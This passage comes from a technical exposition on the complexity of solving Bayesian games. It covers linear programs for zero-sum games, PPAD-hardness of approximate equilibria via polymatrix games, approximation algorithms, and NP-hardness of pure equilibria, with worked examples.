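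In the ten-type game, the variables are the thirty probabilities and the ten v(s). The constraints are thirty inequalities of the form v(s) ≤ W(s, b), ten equations, and the requirement that each probability be non-negative. A single minimum over complete plans would require an inequality for each of the 3¹⁰ plans, but a separate minimum over three actions for each of the ten types requires only 30. With twenty types for each player, the program has 80 variables and 60 inequalities, while the program for the table has about 3.5 billion of each.

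The classic polynomial-time guarantee for linear programs allows more arithmetic operations when the input numbers have more digits, as Huiberts (2026) explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose operation count has a bound that does not depend on the number of digits. Kalai (2026) describes it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The number of operations needed to solve a zero-sum Bayesian game is therefore bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of types and actions alone.

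### A game with two types each

Ponssard and Sorin give an example small enough to solve by hand. Ida can stay out, which always gives her 0, or go in. Jon chooses left or right. Each player has two types, and the table shows what Ida wins from Jon if she goes in.

| | Jon type A: left | Jon type A: right | Jon type B: left | Jon type B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ida type 1** | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
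| **Ida type 2** | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose that Ida's types are equally likely, that Jon has type A with probability 3/4, and that the two draws are independent. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that Ida's types go in. The program maximises v(A) + v(B) subject to

1. v(A) ≤ (3/8)(x₁ + x₂), for A choosing left;
2. v(A) ≤ (3/8)(2x₂ − x₁), for A choosing right;
3. v(B) ≤ (1/8)(x₁ + x₂), for B choosing left;
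4. v(B) ≤ −(1/8)(x₁ + x₂), for B choosing right.

If x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1, the first two inequalities allow v(A) = 9/16 and the fourth allows v(B) = −3/16. The total is 3/8, so Ida can guarantee an average of 3/8.

Adding two-thirds of inequality 1, one-third of inequality 2 and all of inequality 4 shows that she cannot guarantee more. The x₁ terms cancel, leaving v(A) + v(B) ≤ (3/8)x₂, which is at most 3/8. The multipliers also give Jon's optimal strategy, in which type A goes left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3, and type B always goes right. Against this strategy, Ida's type 1 averages 0 whether she goes in or not, and type 2 averages 3/4 by going in. This is an example of linear-programming duality. Every linear program has a dual, whose solution gives the multipliers for the tightest bound. When the original program has an optimum, that bound equals it. For a zero-sum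 game, the dual is player 2's own linear program.

Ida's type 1 gains nothing on average by going in, but she must do so half the time. If she always stayed out, Jon's type A would do best to go left every time, and then she would gain by going in.

The same calculation works for any independent prior. If Ida has type 1 with probability p and Jon has type A with probability q, the value is 0 when q ≤ 1/2 and (2q − 1) times the smaller of 1 and 3(1 − p)/2 when q > 1/2. Ponssard and Sorin proved that with independent types the value is always concave in player 1's type probabilities and convex in player 2's. The formula also shows how much each player gains by keeping their type secret. If Jon learned Ida's type before playing, the value would be 0 when she had type 1 and 1/2 when she had type 2, an average of 1/4, so secrecy is worth 1/8 to her. If Ida learned Jon's type instead, the average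 would rise to 9/16, so secrecy is worth 3/16 to him.

### Why correlation adds no difficulty

Ponssard and Sorin's program assumes independent types, but the version above works for any prior. Correlation changes only the coefficients p(t, s), which already include what player 2's type reveals about player 1's, so the program stays the same size. But correlation can change the game's value. If each type in the example has probability 1/2, the value is 0 when the draws are independent, and 1/2 when Ida's type 2 always meets Jon's type A and her type 1 always meets his type B. In a companion paper, *Some Results on Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information*, Ponssard and Sorin found that dependent types complicate the theory considerably, but that many of their results for independent types have counterparts in the dependent case.

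A mediator who correlates the players' actions does not change the expected payoff. In any correlated equilibrium, player 1 could ignore the recommendation and play an optimal strategy, so obeying must give player 1 at least v in expectation. By the same argument, player 2 must lose at most v in expectation by obeying, so the expected payoff is exactly v. The same holds for coarse correlated equilibria, because the players can choose these deviations before seeing their recommendations.

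The linear program also yields a correlated equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is one. The mediator can draw an action for each type of each player independently, using the optimal probabilities, and recommend the resulting plans.

### From types to polytopes

The same method solves any two-player zero-sum polytope game whose description lists the constraints on the players' strategies. Suppose player 1 chooses x ≥ 0 with Ex = e, player 2 chooses y ≥ 0 with Fy = f, and player 1's payoff is xᵀAy, where the matrices E, F and A and the vectors e and f are known.

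Once player 1 has fixed x, player 2's best reply is the solution of a linear program: minimise xᵀAy over the permitted y. By duality, this minimum equals the maximum of fᵀv subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx. The vector v has one entry for each equation in Fy = f, and there is one inequality for each coordinate of y. Player 1 can therefore choose x and v together:

maximise fᵀv, subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

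In a Bayesian game, each equation in Fy = f requires one type's probabilities to add up to 1, so there is one v(s) per type.

Suppose a smuggler and a patrol each drive from the north-west corner to the south-east corner of the street grid in the previous section. The patrol wants to share as many street segments with the smuggler as possible. If the patrol uses segment e with probability f(e) and the smuggler uses it with probability g(e), they share Σ f(e) · g(e) segments on average. The dual variable v(j) is the smallest number of shared segments the smuggler can expect between junction j and the destination. The linear program maximises v at the start, subject to v(j) ≤ f(j, k) + v(k) for each segment from j to k and v = 0 at the destination. It has 340 variables and 220 such inequalities, although each driver has 184,756 routes.

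This approach helped most with game trees. Ponssard and Sorin's program already covers games that continue after the players learn their types, including games with several rounds. But for each type, their strategies assign a probability to every complete plan for the rest of the game, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the length of play. The sequence form avoids this growth too. Romanovskii published the central idea in 1962, but it became widely known only after Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed it in the 1990s. For Kuhn poker, the program has 20 variables (13 sequences for one player, and one dual variable for each of the other's seven equations) and 13 inequalities, compared with 65 variables and 64 inequalities in the program for the table. Because the sequence form is never much larger than the tree, zero-sum game trees with perfect recall can be solved in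 polynomial time.

### Short descriptions that do not help

A zero-sum game with a short description can still be hard to solve. Suppose each player in a circuit game picks a string of 100 bits, and a circuit with a few hundred gates computes the payoff, 0 or 1. The description fits on a few pages, but each player has 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies. Finding the exact value of such games is EXP-complete. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2008) credit this result to *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) and give a second proof in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*.

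The proof begins with a game in table form whose value shows whether a circuit of AND and OR gates outputs 1. The table has two columns for each wire, "carries 1" and "carries 0". The column player divides probability among the columns to avoid a loss, meaning a negative expected payoff, while the row player looks for a row that causes one. If wire w is the AND of wires u and v, one row has payoff −1 in the column "w carries 1" and +1 in "u carries 1". To avoid a loss in that row, the column player must give "u carries 1" at least as much probability as "w carries 1". A second row does the same for v, and further rows handle OR gates, fix the inputs, give every wire equal weight and require the output to be 1. The column player can avoid a loss in every row exactly when the circuit outputs 1.

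An exponentially long computation corresponds to an exponentially large circuit with a very regular pattern, so a small circuit can compute any entry in the payoff table of the corresponding game. The value of that game gives the result of the long computation. *DValue for Boolean games is EXP-complete* (Ianovski, 2014) adapts an earlier proof for circuit games to games in which each player sets some of the variables of a logical formula, and one player tries to make the formula true while the other tries to make it false.

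Approximating the value is probably easier. An exactly optimal strategy may take exponential space to write down, but Lipton and Young (2002) show in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that a player can always do nearly as well by choosing at random from a short list of pure strategies. If each player has 2¹⁰⁰ strategies and an error of 0.1 is allowed, about 3,500 entries are enough. To check whether the value is clearly above or clearly below a threshold, one could take such a list for each player and compute the average payoff over all pairs of entries. If the value is clearly above the threshold, player 1 has a list that keeps this average above it whatever list player 2 uses, and if the value is clearly below, player 2 has a list that keeps the average below it whatever list player 1 uses.

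The class S₂P consists of problems in which one of two sides has a short answer that beats every answer from the other side, and the correct output depends on which side has it. Fortnow and colleagues proved that approximating the value of a circuit game is complete for the "promise" version of this class, which ignores cases too close to the threshold. The problem is hard even when large errors are allowed, because any such contest is a circuit game with value 1 or 0, and any estimate with an error below 1/2 distinguishes them.

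They also gave a randomised algorithm that finds nearly optimal strategies in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. If P equalled NP, approximating the value would take only polynomial time, but computing it exactly would still take exponential time. Approximating the value to within a constant *factor* appears harder than to within a fixed error, because it requires distinguishing a value of 0 from an exponentially small positive one. The constant-factor problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but it is at least as hard as every question of the form "for every y, is there a z such that…?" where a computer can quickly check any given y and z.

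Circuit games and Bayesian games already differ in how hard it is to find a best reply. If player 1 always plays the same string in a circuit game, player 2 must find an input that makes the circuit output 0, which is as hard as SAT. In the ten-type Bayesian game, player 2 compares three numbers for each type. The Bayesian payoff is linear in a small number of probabilities, and a small number of linear constraints define their permitted values. No polynomial-time method can rewrite every circuit game in this form, because the linear program would then solve an EXP-complete problem in polynomial time.

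A zero-sum game can also be easy to solve for other reasons. In a stochastic game with perfect information, a token moves around a graph, and at each position either one of the players or chance picks the next move. There can be exponentially many strategies that fix one move for each position, and a sequence of moves can be arbitrarily long because the token can return to earlier positions. Kalai nevertheless reports a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an optimal strategy.

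## Nash equilibrium in two-player general-sum Bayesian games

The linear program for a zero-sum game works because player 2's best reply is also the reply that hurts player 1 most. In a general-sum game, player 2's best reply need not be the one that hurts player 1 most, so the method fails. If each player has only one possible type, the problem is to find a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, which is PPAD-complete. With more types, the problem stays in PPAD, but even rough approximation becomes hard.

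### Types as separate players

In 1974 Howson and Rosenthal replaced a two-player Bayesian game with a game in which every type is a player in its own right. This is the agent form. Suppose that Kit has types K1 and K2, Lea has types L1 and L2, and each of them chooses 0 or 1. Whichever types meet, only one of the two people can win anything:

| Types that meet | Probability | Who can win 1, and when |
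|---|---|---|
| K1 and L1 | 0.4 | Kit, if the choices match |
| K2 and L1 | 0.2 | Lea, if the choices match |
| K2 and L2 | 0.3 | Kit, if the choices match |
| K1 and L2 | 0.1 | Lea, if the choices differ |

K1 has a total probability of 0.5, so K1 expects to meet L1 with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and L2 with probability 0.2. In the agent form, K1 plays one game against L1, with Kit's payoffs multiplied by 0.8, and another against L2, with Kit's payoffs multiplied by 0.2. K1 must use the same strategy in both games and receives the sum of the two payoffs. The same calculation gives K2 weights of 0.4 for L1 and 0.6 for L2. It gives L1 weights of 2/3 for K1 and 1/3 for K2, and L2 weights of 1/4 for K1 and 3/4 for K2. K1 and K2 never meet, so they play no game against each other.

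Any game with this structure is a polymatrix game, in which pairs of players play two-player games and each player uses the same strategy in all of their games and receives the sum of the payoffs. In Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos's general formula, type t's payoff against type s is u₁(t, s, a, b) multiplied by p(t, s)/p(t), where p(t) is the total probability of t. Summing over s gives type t's expected payoff in the Bayesian game.

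In the example, K1 wants to match L1, L1 wants to match K2, K2 wants to match L2, and L2 wants to differ from K1. If K1 chose 1 with probability above 1/2, L2 would choose 0, K2 would copy L2, L1 would copy K2, and K1 would do best to choose 0, a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so K1 randomises evenly. This is a best reply only if L1 does too, and the same argument applies to L1, K2 and L2 in turn. The only equilibrium therefore has all four types choosing 0 and 1 with equal probability.

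The Bayesian game and its agent form have the same exact equilibria if every type has positive probability, but their approximate equilibria differ. In an ε-equilibrium of the agent form, no type can gain more than ε by deviating, while the Bayesian game only limits each player's average gain over their types to ε. If payoffs lie in [0, 1], a type with probability 0.01 can therefore play as badly as possible and lower the player's average payoff by at most 0.01. The results below use the per-type condition unless they mention the average.

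### Why the problem stays in PPAD

If each of the two players has ten types and three actions, the agent form has twenty players. Its full payoff table would have 3²⁰ cells, as many as the normal form of the Bayesian game. Because the agent form is polymatrix, it can instead be represented by a 3 × 3 table of payoff pairs for each of the 100 pairs of opposing types.

Nash's existence proof uses a function that adjusts every player's strategy at once. It raises the probability of each action that would earn more than the player's current payoff, in proportion to the gain, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A strategy profile is an equilibrium exactly when this function leaves it unchanged. On the normal form of the ten-type game, the function would act on 118,098 probabilities, one for each plan of each player. On the agent form it acts on only 60, and each gain is a sum over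 ten opposing types, so the function is quick to compute. By Sperner's lemma, its approximate fixed points lie at the ends of lines, as they do for ordinary games.

Computing an exact equilibrium is also in PPAD. As in an ordinary two-player game, the equilibrium conditions are linear once we know the supports, so some equilibrium has rational probabilities with a polynomial number of digits. A path-following method like the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds one.

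### Rubinstein's theorem

Rubinstein (2014) proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that, for some constant ε, finding an equilibrium in which no type can gain more than ε by deviating is PPAD-complete for two players with 14 actions each. The difficulty comes entirely from the growing number of types, since with one type per player the game would be a fixed-size 14 × 14 table.

The theorem follows from another result in the same paper. Rubinstein showed that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for polymatrix games in which each player has two actions and plays against at most three others. The hard games are also bipartite: the players form two sides, and each plays only against players on the other side. To turn such a game into a Bayesian one, we reverse the agent form, so that the players on the left become Kit's types and those on the right become Lea's. The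 prior picks one of the linked pairs uniformly at random, and Kit and Lea play that pair's game. A type with three opponents meets each of them a third of the time, so its expected payoff is a third of its polymatrix payoff.

Two actions are enough if payoffs can depend on both players' types, as in the definition used so far. Rubinstein uses a more restrictive definition, in which Kit's payoff depends on both actions but only on Kit's own type. Lea's action must then indicate which of her types is playing. Rubinstein assigns colours to the types so that no two types with a common opponent have the same colour. Each type has at most three opponents, each of which has at most two other opponents, so at most six types can conflict with it and seven colours suffice. An action now consists of a colour and a 0 or 1, so there are 14 actions. A player who names the wrong colour gets nothing, while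 two players who both name the right colour get at least 1/2 each, so in any approximate equilibrium the types nearly always name their own colour.

If we instead measure accuracy by a player's average gain from deviating, a small fraction of the types can play arbitrarily. With m equally likely types, an average gain of at most ε/m still guarantees that no type gains more than ε, so the problem remains PPAD-hard for average errors of order 1/m. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture would imply hardness at a constant average error.

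The prior in the hard games is sparse, since each type can meet at most three others. *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2020) proves that exact equilibria are hard to find even in polymatrix games whose links form a single path, with up to 400 actions per player, so they are also hard to find in Bayesian games in which each type can meet at most two others. Approximate equilibria are easier to find in these games, since, as Rubinstein notes, Barman and others found a polynomial-time approximation scheme for polymatrix games whose links form a tree, such as a path.

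### From End-of-Line to a polymatrix game

The proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for four players places the hidden line in three-dimensional space. A line with up to 2ⁿ nodes fits into three dimensions only if its bends are exponentially small, so the proof establishes hardness only for exponentially small errors. Rubinstein builds on work by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis and uses 2n + 2 dimensions, which have room for exponentially many cubes with sides of length 1/4.

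The construction first makes the line change one bit at a time. Each position on the line records the current node, the next node, and a bit that marks whether the line is computing the next node or copying it over the current one. Each position corresponds to a small cube within a large cube, and consecutive positions correspond to neighbouring small cubes. A continuous function on the large cube then pushes points forwards along the centre of the line and in one fixed direction far from it, with a gradual change in between. Except near the unknown ends of lines, the function moves every point by at least some constant distance, so even an approximate fixed point with a constant error reveals an end.

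The next step is to build a generalized circuit that computes this function. It takes a point y, determines which small cube contains it, runs the successor and predecessor circuits of End-of-Line on that cube's position, calculates the displacement and adds it to y. A final set of gates requires the result to equal y. If every gate is correct to within ε, the value of y is an approximate fixed point.

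The gates' errors cause three difficulties:

- **Comparisons.** A comparison gate may output anything when its inputs are nearly equal, so the circuit can misjudge the cube when y is close to a boundary. The circuit therefore averages the displacements at a constant number of slightly shifted copies of y. Away from the corners, at most one copy can be too close to a boundary. At the corners, where several boundaries meet, the function has the same displacement in every adjoining cube, so the choice of cube does not matter.
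- **Long calculations.** Small errors could add up over many gates. Logic gates prevent this, because they restore each value to nearly 0 or 1.
- **Repeated use.** Many gates may need the same number, but each player in the final game can have only a few opponents. The circuit converts the number into a fixed quantity of bits, copies the bits through a tree of NOT gates, and turns each copy back into a number.

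A polymatrix game can then simulate every gate. Each variable becomes a player with actions 0 and 1, and its value is the probability of choosing 1. Halving a number, for example, uses an input player u, an output player v and a helper w. The helper gets 1/2 for choosing 0 when u chooses 1, and it gets 1 for choosing 1 when v chooses 1. Player v gets 1 for choosing the opposite of w. Let P and Q be the probabilities that u and v choose 1. If Q were greater than P/2, the helper would choose 1 and v would respond with 0, making Q equal to 0. If Q were less than P/2, the helper would choose 0 and v would respond with 1, making Q equal to 1. Both cases are contradictions, so Q = P/2 in every exact equilibrium. Since u and v interact only with w, they can be types of one player in a Bayesian game, with w a type of the other.

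### A simpler circuit and an explicit constant

Rubinstein proved that the problem is hard for some constant error but did not calculate the constant, which is probably extremely small because the proof has many steps. His theorem therefore leaves open whether a fast algorithm could achieve an error of 0.001. In *Pure-Circuit*, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) found a much larger constant by starting from circuits with no arithmetic. Every variable in these circuits is 0, 1 or undetermined, and three kinds of gate are enough: NOT, AND and PURIFY. NOT and AND gates give their usual output when their inputs determine it, and can output anything otherwise.

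Without PURIFY, one could satisfy every gate by leaving all variables undetermined. A PURIFY gate has one input u and two outputs, v and w. If u is 0 or 1, both outputs copy it. If u is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. The game for this gate has the following payoffs:

| | u chooses 0 | u chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **v chooses 0** | v gets 1/3 | v gets 0 |
| **v chooses 1** | v gets 0 | v gets 1 |
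| **w chooses 0** | w gets 1 | w gets 0 |
| **w chooses 1** | w gets 0 | w gets 1/3 |

If u chooses 1 with probability q, then v prefers 1 when q is above 1/4, and w prefers 1 when q is above 3/4. No value of q makes both of them indifferent, so at least one always chooses a single action. The NOT gate is simpler: its output player gets 1 for differing from the input. The example with Kit and Lea is a circuit of three copying gates and one NOT gate in a circle. No assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies it, and in its equilibrium every variable is 1/2.

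These games work when players choose only actions within 1/3 of the best one. An ε-approximate equilibrium is less strict, because it also allows a small probability of choosing a much worse action. Deligkas and colleagues therefore treat probabilities close to 0 or 1 as 0 or 1, and use chains of NOT gates to sharpen weak signals. This proves PPAD-hardness for every ε below 2√73 − 17, about 0.088, in bipartite polymatrix games with two actions and at most three opponents per player. The same constant holds for two-player Bayesian games with two actions per player, if payoffs are scaled so that each type's expected payoff lies between 0 and 1.

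Fast algorithms exist for larger errors, and one achieves an error of 1/2 with any number of types and actions. It starts with any strategy for Kit, finds Lea's best reply to it, and then finds Kit's best reply to Lea. Kit then plays each of his two strategies with probability 1/2, while Lea keeps hers. Each type of Kit plays a best reply half the time, and each type of Lea plays a best reply to one of Kit's two strategies, so no type can gain more than 1/2 by deviating. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou devised this algorithm for payoff tables, but it needs only best replies, which players in a Bayesian game can find separately for each type.

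For two actions, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos reduce the error to about 0.191. Their algorithm starts with every type undecided. It marks a type as favouring an action when that action is best however the undecided types turn out, and repeats until nothing changes. Each decided type then plays its favoured action with probability 1 − p, and each undecided type plays both actions with equal probability. By deviating, a decided type can gain at most p and an undecided type at most (1 − 2p)/(4(1 − p)). The algorithm sets p = (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.191, which makes the two bounds equal, so decided types play their favoured action with probability about 0.809. The complexity of the problem is unknown for errors between 0.088 and 0.191.

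### Small-support search

For games given as payoff tables, by contrast, the algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time at any constant accuracy. Suppose each player has N pure strategies, and let x and y be the players' mixed strategies in some exact equilibrium. Draw k pure strategies independently from x and k from y, and let each player choose at random from their own list.

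For any pure strategy of player 1, the payoff against player 2's list is an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average differs from the payoff against y by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−kε²/2). There are 2N pure strategies to check for the two players, so the probability that any of them fails is at most 4N·e^(−kε²/2). This is less than 1 when

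k > (2/ε²) · ln(4N).

Some pair of lists of this length therefore passes every check. Let v be player 1's payoff in the exact equilibrium. Every strategy on player 1's list is a best reply to y, so it gives player 1 at least v − ε/2 against player 2's list. No strategy gives player 1 more than v + ε/2 against that list, so player 1 can gain at most ε by switching strategies. The same argument applies to player 2. An algorithm can try all pairs of lists in about N^((log N)/ε²) steps.

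In a Bayesian game with m types and A actions per player, N is Aᵐ and ln N is m · ln A, so the lists stay short. With three actions and an error of 0.1, each list needs 2,475 entries, chosen from 59,049 plans, when there are ten types, and 4,672 entries, chosen from about 3.5 billion plans, when there are twenty. But the number of possible lists grows much faster, because doubling the number of types nearly doubles the number of entries on a list and squares the number of candidates for each entry. The number of lists for one player has about 11,800 digits with ten types and 44,600 with twenty. The search time is therefore exponential in the square of the number of types, although it is only quasi-polynomial in the length of the table.

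For Bayesian games, it is better to search over each type's action probabilities directly. With two actions, rounding each type's probability to the nearest tenth changes every expected payoff by at most 0.05, so after rounding an exact equilibrium, no type can gain more than 0.1 by deviating. Each type has 11 possible probabilities, which gives 11²⁰ combinations if each player has ten types. The search still takes exponential time, but the exponent grows with the number of types rather than its square.

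### Why tables are easier, and how much easier

The same polymatrix games also yield hard two-player games given as payoff tables, but the conversion loses accuracy. A table has no prior to pick a linked pair, so each player must choose one of the n polymatrix players on their side as well as an action for it. A side game gives them an incentive to spread their choices evenly. Each polymatrix player is then chosen only about 1/n of the time, so even a large gain for it adds little to the overall payoff. For this reason, *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* proves hardness for inverse-polynomial errors but not constant ones. In a Bayesian game, the prior picks the pair and per-type accuracy measures a type's gain given that it has come up, so the 1/n factor does not shrink the gain.

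*Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), by Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, reduces the loss by letting each player choose a block of √n polymatrix players and an action for each of them. Two blocks have about three links between them on average, so gains no longer shrink as n grows. The resulting table has about 2^√n strategies per player. If N is that number, then log N = √n and 2ⁿ = N^(log N). An algorithm much faster than small-support search would therefore solve the original problem in subexponential time.

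Their lower bound relied on both the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture and the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, because some of the polymatrix players can still behave badly in the block game. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* removed the need for the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Rubinstein used error-correcting codes to spread the information about each node of the line over many coordinates, so that an approximate fixed point is useful even if a small fraction of its coordinates are wrong. Reading a coded node normally requires looking at most of it, so most of the proof consists of finding a code for which a block of about √n coordinates is enough.

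*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends the lower bound to errors ε that shrink as the table grows. Under both assumptions, the exponent (log N)/ε² of small-support search is essentially optimal as long as ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. Blocks of equal size would give a lower bound with an exponent of only (log N)/ε, so Golowich gives one player large blocks and the other small ones, and limits which combinations of actions the first player can choose within a block.

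None of this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for some moderate constant error. For two-player games given as payoff tables, the best guaranteed error fell from 0.75 to 0.5, 0.382, 0.364 and then 0.3393, where it stayed for fifteen years before reaching 1/3 in 2023. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. Like the algorithms behind the previous two records, this one first adjusts both strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains, until no small change helps. It then combines the resulting strategies with others from a linear program. The earlier ways of combining them had worst cases that exactly matched their guarantees, so improving the guarantee required a new construction rather than just a better analysis. The AI coding system OpenAI Codex proposed the candidate algorithms and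 developed the proof.

Approximation guarantees get worse with more players. A classical algorithm achieves an error of 1 − 1/k in k-player games given as payoff tables, and the errors of later algorithms also approach 1 as k grows. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason. Under the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, for every constant ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players C for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time. C depends on ε. For example, two players are not enough when ε is 0.31, because Li and Li's algorithm solves that case in polynomial time.

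The proof turns a hard two-player game, given as a payoff table, into a game with C players. Each player submits a sequence of action pairs from the original game, one for each of several rounds. In every round, a filter reduces the weight of pairs that score badly against the other players' pairs, and a player wins 1 only if their sequence keeps its full weight to the end. Few players can win, so the average payoff is close to zero whatever they do. But if no round's distribution yields an approximate equilibrium of the original game, a player could win almost certainly by submitting the best-scoring pair for every round. Players would then gain nearly 1 on average by deviating. An ε-approximate equilibrium of the new game rules this out, so some round must yield an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

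### The exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD

These lower bounds rest on the hypothesis that solving End-of-Line instances whose two circuits have total length n takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of any fixed power of log n. For example, a running time of 2^(n/(log n)⁵) would be consistent with the hypothesis, but 2^(n^0.99) would not.

The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis makes no such allowance, since any algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with three variables per clause) whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables refutes it. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic's model Claude presented in 2026 have such an exponent, but Deng and colleagues point out that they reduce it only by powers of log n. The 3-SAT formula for an End-of-Line instance is longer than the circuits only by a constant factor, so applying the new algorithms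 to it reduces the exponent by no more than the PPAD hypothesis already permits. Rubinstein also cites lower bounds showing that algorithms that can run the two circuits but not inspect their gates need exponentially many runs, so refuting the PPAD hypothesis would require using the way the circuits are built.

For Bayesian games, the hypothesis would make exhaustive search nearly optimal. Golowich combines it with the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture to assume that, for some constant error, finding an approximate equilibrium takes time 2^Ω̃(m) in bipartite polymatrix games with m players on each side, where each player has two actions and at most three opponents. A prior that picks a pair of opponents at random turns each of these games into a two-player Bayesian game with m types per player. Finding an equilibrium to within a small constant error would then take time nearly exponential in the number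 of types, which is roughly the running time of the search over rounded probabilities.

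## Pure equilibria and auctions

Every Bayesian game has a mixed equilibrium, but not necessarily a pure one, in which each type picks one action with certainty. When a game is given as a table, it is easy to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists by checking each cell, but the table of a Bayesian game can be exponentially longer than the game's description. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2008) that the problem is NP-complete for Bayesian games, even for symmetric two-player games in which all combinations of types are equally likely.

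The problem is in NP because a pure equilibrium specifies one action per type, and checking it only requires comparing each type's payoffs from its possible actions. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard by turning set cover, another NP-complete problem, into a game.

### Set cover as a Bayesian game

Set cover is the problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection can together include every element. Suppose a fire station at X would serve villages a and b, one at Y would serve b and c, and one at Z would serve c and d. The two stations at X and Z would be enough to serve all four villages. If the station at Z served only d, no two stations would be enough.

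In the corresponding game, Mia and Ned each have k types, here two, and all combinations of types are equally likely. Each player names a station or a village. The payoffs are the same for all types:

| Own choice | Opponent names a station | Opponent names a village |
|---|---|---|
| **Station** | 1 | 2 if the station serves the village, otherwise 1 |
| **Village** | −6 if the station serves the village, otherwise 3 | −6 |

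Suppose each player names station X when they have their first type and station Z when they have their second. Every village has one of these stations, so a player who names a village gets −6 half the time and 3 half the time, an average of −1.5. A player who names a station gets 1, so this is a pure equilibrium.

Now suppose Z serves only d. If both players name only stations, the stations named by Mia's two types leave some village unserved, and Ned could get 3 by naming it. So in any equilibrium, someone must name a village. Suppose one of Ned's types does. Mia would then average at most −1.5 by naming a village, so she names only stations. She can average at least 1.5 by naming a station that serves Ned's village, so in equilibrium one of her types must name a station that serves a village he names. But then Ned averages at most −1.5 by naming that village and would do better to name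 a station, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

Replacing −6 with −3k extends the argument to any collection of sets, so a pure equilibrium exists exactly when k sets are enough. It is hard to find choices that are best replies to each other, even though each type's payoffs and best reply are easy to compute.

Since the payoffs do not depend on the types, the types serve only as private randomness. Two equally likely types let a player mix two actions in equal proportions, but not three. The version without a pure equilibrium has a mixed one in which every type names each station with probability 1/3. Naming a village then gives a payoff of at most 0.

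### Allowing a small error

In an ε-approximate pure equilibrium, no type can gain more than ε by switching actions. Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2013), in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that for payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.004, it is NP-hard to distinguish two-player games that have a pure equilibrium from those that have no ε-approximate pure equilibrium.

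The construction starts from the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbouring vertices differ, where every vertex has four neighbours. Each player's type is a vertex. With probability 1/5 both players get the same random vertex, and with probability 4/5 they get the two ends of a random edge. Each player names a colour and one side of a coin. If they name the same colour for the same vertex, or different colours for neighbours, both get 1. Otherwise, player 1 wins a stake if the sides match, and player 2 wins it if they differ.

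If the graph has a valid colouring, both players can follow it and always get 1. If it has none, some pair of types must be in conflict. Each type meets five equally likely opponents, with a different stake for each from the list 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64. If a type in conflict turns over its coin, it wins some stakes and loses others. These cannot cancel out, because each stake is more than the sum of all the smaller ones, so the type's average payoff changes by at least 0.02/5 = 0.004. In each conflict, one player would win the stake by turning over the coin and the other would lose it, so the changes for all types add up to zero. Some type must therefore gain at least 0.004.

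This proof needs correlated types, because each vertex has to meet its own small group of opponents. When the two players' types are independent, all of a player's types face the same distribution of opponents. Austrin and colleagues use this fact in an algorithm that finds an approximate pure equilibrium whenever an exact one exists. For k types and n actions per player, it works as follows:

1. Pick about 40 · ln(nk)/ε² of each player's types at random, and guess the action that each one takes in the exact equilibrium. If the guesses are right, they give good estimates of what every action pays every type.
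2. Solve a linear program for mixed strategies that use only nearly optimal actions and give payoffs close to these estimates.
3. Draw one action for each type from its mixed strategy. With many types, the random errors mostly average out. With few types, search all pure strategies instead.

Trying all the guesses takes about n to the power (ln n + ln k)/ε² steps, which is quasi-polynomial. The approximate problem with independent types is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard, since NP-hardness would give every problem in NP a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The exact problem, however, is NP-hard even when the types are independent and equally likely, by Conitzer and Sandholm's theorem.

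Austrin and colleagues also give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The Hidden Clique problem starts with n vertices, where each pair is linked with probability 1/2. Someone then secretly picks C · ln n of the vertices, for some constant C, and links all of them to each other. The task is to find this group. Exhaustive search takes quasi-polynomial time, while the best polynomial-time algorithm they cite needs a group of about √n vertices. They prove that finding a pure equilibrium to within 1/30 is at least as hard as Hidden Clique, even when all combinations of types are equally likely and an exact pure equilibrium exists. Here too the types serve as private coins, with each type choosing a different member of the hidden group.

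### A compressed prior

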